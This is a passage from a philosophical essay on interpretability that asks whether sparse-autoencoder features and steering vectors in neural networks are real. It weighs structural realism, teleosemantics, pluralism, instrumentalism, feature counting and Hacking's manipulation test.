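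A structural realist can say only that *the Arabic latent* belongs to a real arrangement, not that the latent itself is real. That seems too cautious for the most stable latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, many latents reappeared as individual directions in nearly every run, which we would not expect if the runs shared only a subspace. The SAE's bias toward sparse descriptions might explain why these directions recur, but the same bias applied to the unstable latents, which still changed between runs. Structural realism is therefore more plausible for the unstable latents than for the stable ones.

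An older objection is that shared structure is too easy to find. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in reply to Bertrand Russell that any collection with enough members has any structure you like if you can choose the relations freely. Similarly, a sufficiently flexible map can make any two networks match on a fixed set of inputs. A structural realist therefore has to specify which relations matter. This choice affects whether two networks count as matching, since inputs can have the same neighbours in both networks but be different distances apart.

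Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, finds a similar difficulty in neuroscience. To show that a pattern of brain activity is robust in Wimsatt's sense, researchers have to find the same pattern again, perhaps in another animal. But connections between neurons vary greatly from brain to brain, and even within one brain over time. So neuroscientists remove detail until they can match the patterns, for example by smoothing the timing of electrical spikes or averaging over a group. Mace considers this good scientific practice but poor support for realism, because nothing independent of the researchers' choices determines which details matter.

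The objection applies to thresholds for matching latents, which researchers also choose. But choosing a level of detail doesn't guarantee a match at that level. Koepke and colleagues could compare broad neighbourhoods of pictures instead of the ten nearest, but that choice wouldn't determine how much a vision model and a language model overlapped. If researchers fix the level of detail before measuring agreement and compare the result with chance, agreement about coarse structure can still be evidence that the structure is real.

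Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, contrasts structural realism with *structural idealism*, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions. Of the five machine-learning papers that Culcu classified, three were idealist and none was structural realist. This is weak evidence about the field, because Culcu classified the papers alone and chose them partly because they were easy to follow. Culcu also suggests that networks should converge across architectures if they discover real patterns. That is reasonable, but convergence doesn't show that networks have discovered real patterns, because networks that construct their representations from the same data could converge too.

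### The modest reading

Landau and Keren think similarity between networks is compatible with a much weaker claim than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, namely that large-scale training leads to "similar useful structures". *An Ontology of Representations* defends a related position, that networks converge on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world" and not on an objective reality behind it. On this reading, two networks may both group photographs of chairs together because people make chairs, sit on them and photograph them, so their agreement isn't evidence that chairs have a special place in nature.

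Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores don't determine what the networks represent. To settle that, they turn to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. A frog's fly detector also responds to other small dark dots, but it may represent flies because responding to flies is what helped frogs survive. Networks have no such evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also give a state its function.

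Shea's idea suggests how to settle what the Arabic latent represents. If training preserved the latent's direction because it helped the network predict Arabic characters, then the latent's activity on non-Arabic text is a mistake and not part of what it represents. Removing the latent's contribution made those predictions worse, which is some evidence that training preserved the direction for this reason.

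A realist can reply that usefulness needs an explanation too. If many networks find the same structure useful for predicting text, the text presumably has that structure, whatever methods researchers use to study the networks. The modest reading is therefore a form of realism about patterns in the data. It leaves conclusion C open only where C extends beyond those patterns to the world itself, which people have described and photographed selectively. On the present evidence, that seems the right place to stop, because researchers have not yet separated the effects of the world from the effects of what people chose to record.

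### More than one correct decomposition

Williams and colleagues argue that this search for a single correct set of features in a network may be mistaken. If networks, like organisms, have several legitimate levels of description, feature splitting is not necessarily a failure. A latent for dogs and several latents for breeds could all be legitimate, and which to use would depend on whether someone wants to control an output, understand how the network generalises or detect deception.

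Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this. They say that the best explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and what they want to do, and they quote a saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". But they still claim that the explanation contained in the network itself is unique, though researchers' explanations may approximate it in various ways.

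Pluralism works well when the descriptions are compatible. Cells are parts of organs, and a dog latent might be active whenever one of the breed latents is. Pluralism works less well for the two XOR algorithms, which are competing descriptions, at the same level, of the steps the network takes to reach its answer. The network could contain both mechanisms, but that would be a further claim to test.

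Pluralists also need a demanding standard of usefulness. Korznikov and colleagues' handicapped SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones on tests of prediction and intervention. Someone who judged decompositions only by such scores would have to accept dictionaries with largely random directions as legitimate. Williams and colleagues also ask for causal understanding, a higher standard that the handicapped SAEs might fail. But the more decompositions a standard rules out, the closer pluralism comes to the realism it was supposed to replace.

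### Describing agreement without features

An instrumentalist can go further and leave features out altogether. If a linear map predicts one network's activations from another's, the result is

x_B ≈ W x_A + c

where x_A and x_B are the two activation vectors for the same input, W is a table of fitted numbers and c is a constant offset. Nothing in this equation refers to features, just as nothing in the twelve equations derived from Perrin's table refers to molecules. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, point out that comparing tables of similarities between inputs also amounts to finding a simple map from one system's activity to the other's. Such comparisons can show that two systems have information in a similar format that they *could* use, but not that either one uses it.

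A realist who accepts Perrin's argument could reply that, without molecules, each of the twelve equations would be unexplained. This reply is weaker for networks because the map between them already has a possible explanation. Both networks respond to the same inputs, and developers trained them on similar data to do similar jobs. By the theorem about models with equal probabilities, a linear map even follows from the match between their predictions, with no reference to features. Apart from molecules, nobody had a comparable reason to expect furnaces and resin grains to yield the same number.

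A good map would also explain agreement about features too easily. Suppose that the map is exact and reversible, and that a dictionary describes network A's activations as a sum of a few directions:

x_A = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Then network B's activations, apart from the offset, are

x_B = f₁(Wd₁) + f₂(Wd₂) + …

Mapping a sparse dictionary for A into B keeps the same number of directions active, so every such dictionary has an equally sparse counterpart for B, even if it has merged "dog" with "animal". Finding that counterpart adds no evidence for the features beyond the evidence for the map. The realist then has to rely on facts about each network separately, such as why its activations have a sparse description at all and whether later layers use the directions in it. Real maps are inexact, so separately trained latents could match more closely than the best linear map predicts. That would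 be an extra fact for features to explain.

Realists can also appeal to economy. Translating between ten networks requires 90 maps if every pair is connected directly, but only 20 if each network is connected to a shared space, counting one map in each direction. Avogadro's number similarly simplified Perrin's results by replacing many comparisons with one quantity. This economy is a reason to take the shared space seriously, but not to prefer one set of directions in it, because rotating the space and adjusting the maps to match would leave every translation unchanged.

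Instrumentalists can still use SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are powerful tools for finding unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. Researchers can use SAEs to suggest hypotheses and then test them by other means, without deciding whether the latents exist in the network.

### Counting features

Chen and Hricko's criterion of countability would help realists if independent methods gave the same number of features. A network has an exact number of neurons, but realists need a count of features. So far researchers don't agree on what to count as one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes the different uses of "feature" to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

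We also can't determine the number of features from the size of an SAE's dictionary, because a larger dictionary can include latents for combinations of features. A network that represents three languages and four topics separately has seven features, but a larger dictionary could contain a latent for each of the twelve language-topic pairs. A large enough dictionary could contain a separate latent for every text.

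Peng and colleagues' theory offers a better test because it implies a definite number of atomic features, M. If the theory is right, the number of distinct, repeatable directions should stop growing once dictionaries are large enough to include all M. About 70% of the directions from their smallest dictionaries persist in larger ones, which is encouraging but doesn't show that new directions stop appearing. A structural realist could instead count the dimensions of a shared subspace, since that number doesn't depend on the choice of axes. But activations usually vary at least slightly in almost every dimension, so the count depends on how much variation a dimension needs to be included.

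The lack of a count doesn't show that features are unreal. People can disagree about how many peaks a mountain range has without doubting that the mountains exist. But without a count, the case for features has no equivalent to one of the best reasons for believing in molecules, which was that very different experiments gave the same number of them.

### Steering as a test of reality

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a different test in 1983. Physicists had sprayed electrons onto a tiny ball of niobium to change its electric charge, and Hacking thought that anything people could use in this way must be real. The equivalent for networks is *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the output.

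Steering can change a model's output in specific ways. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes vectors that make a model answer an English question in Mandarin, or restate a Python program in JavaScript. The programming vectors worked in two models from different companies, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding vectors for several concepts together could steer a model towards all of them at once. These results are hard to explain unless the activations contain something related to language.

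It is less clear whether that something is a single feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak hypothesis that *some* features are approximately directions from the strong one that all or nearly all are. It notes that steering often works even when the conditions for a linear feature only partly hold. SAEs with partly random latents also scored as well as fully trained ones at making targeted changes. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, SAEs do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering. If success at manipulation were the test of whether a method had found the real units, these results would favor the simpler methods over SAEs.

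Mace objects to Hacking's test in neuroscience because interventions on the brain are too coarse to show exactly what has the causal power. Researchers can change a network's activations as precisely as they like, but the result is still ambiguous because one vector can be the sum of others. Suppose u and w are perpendicular vectors of length one, and d is the vector of length one halfway between them. Adding 10d is then the same operation as adding about 7.1u and 7.1w, so its success can't show whether the network's unit is d or whether u and w are separate units.

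Researchers can find out more by pushing along u and w separately. If later layers respond only to d, in proportion to its strength, each push will have the same kind of effect, and pushing along u while pushing equally hard against w will have no effect. If later layers respond to u and w in different ways, the separate pushes will have different effects, and d is a mixture of two features even if it steers the model well.
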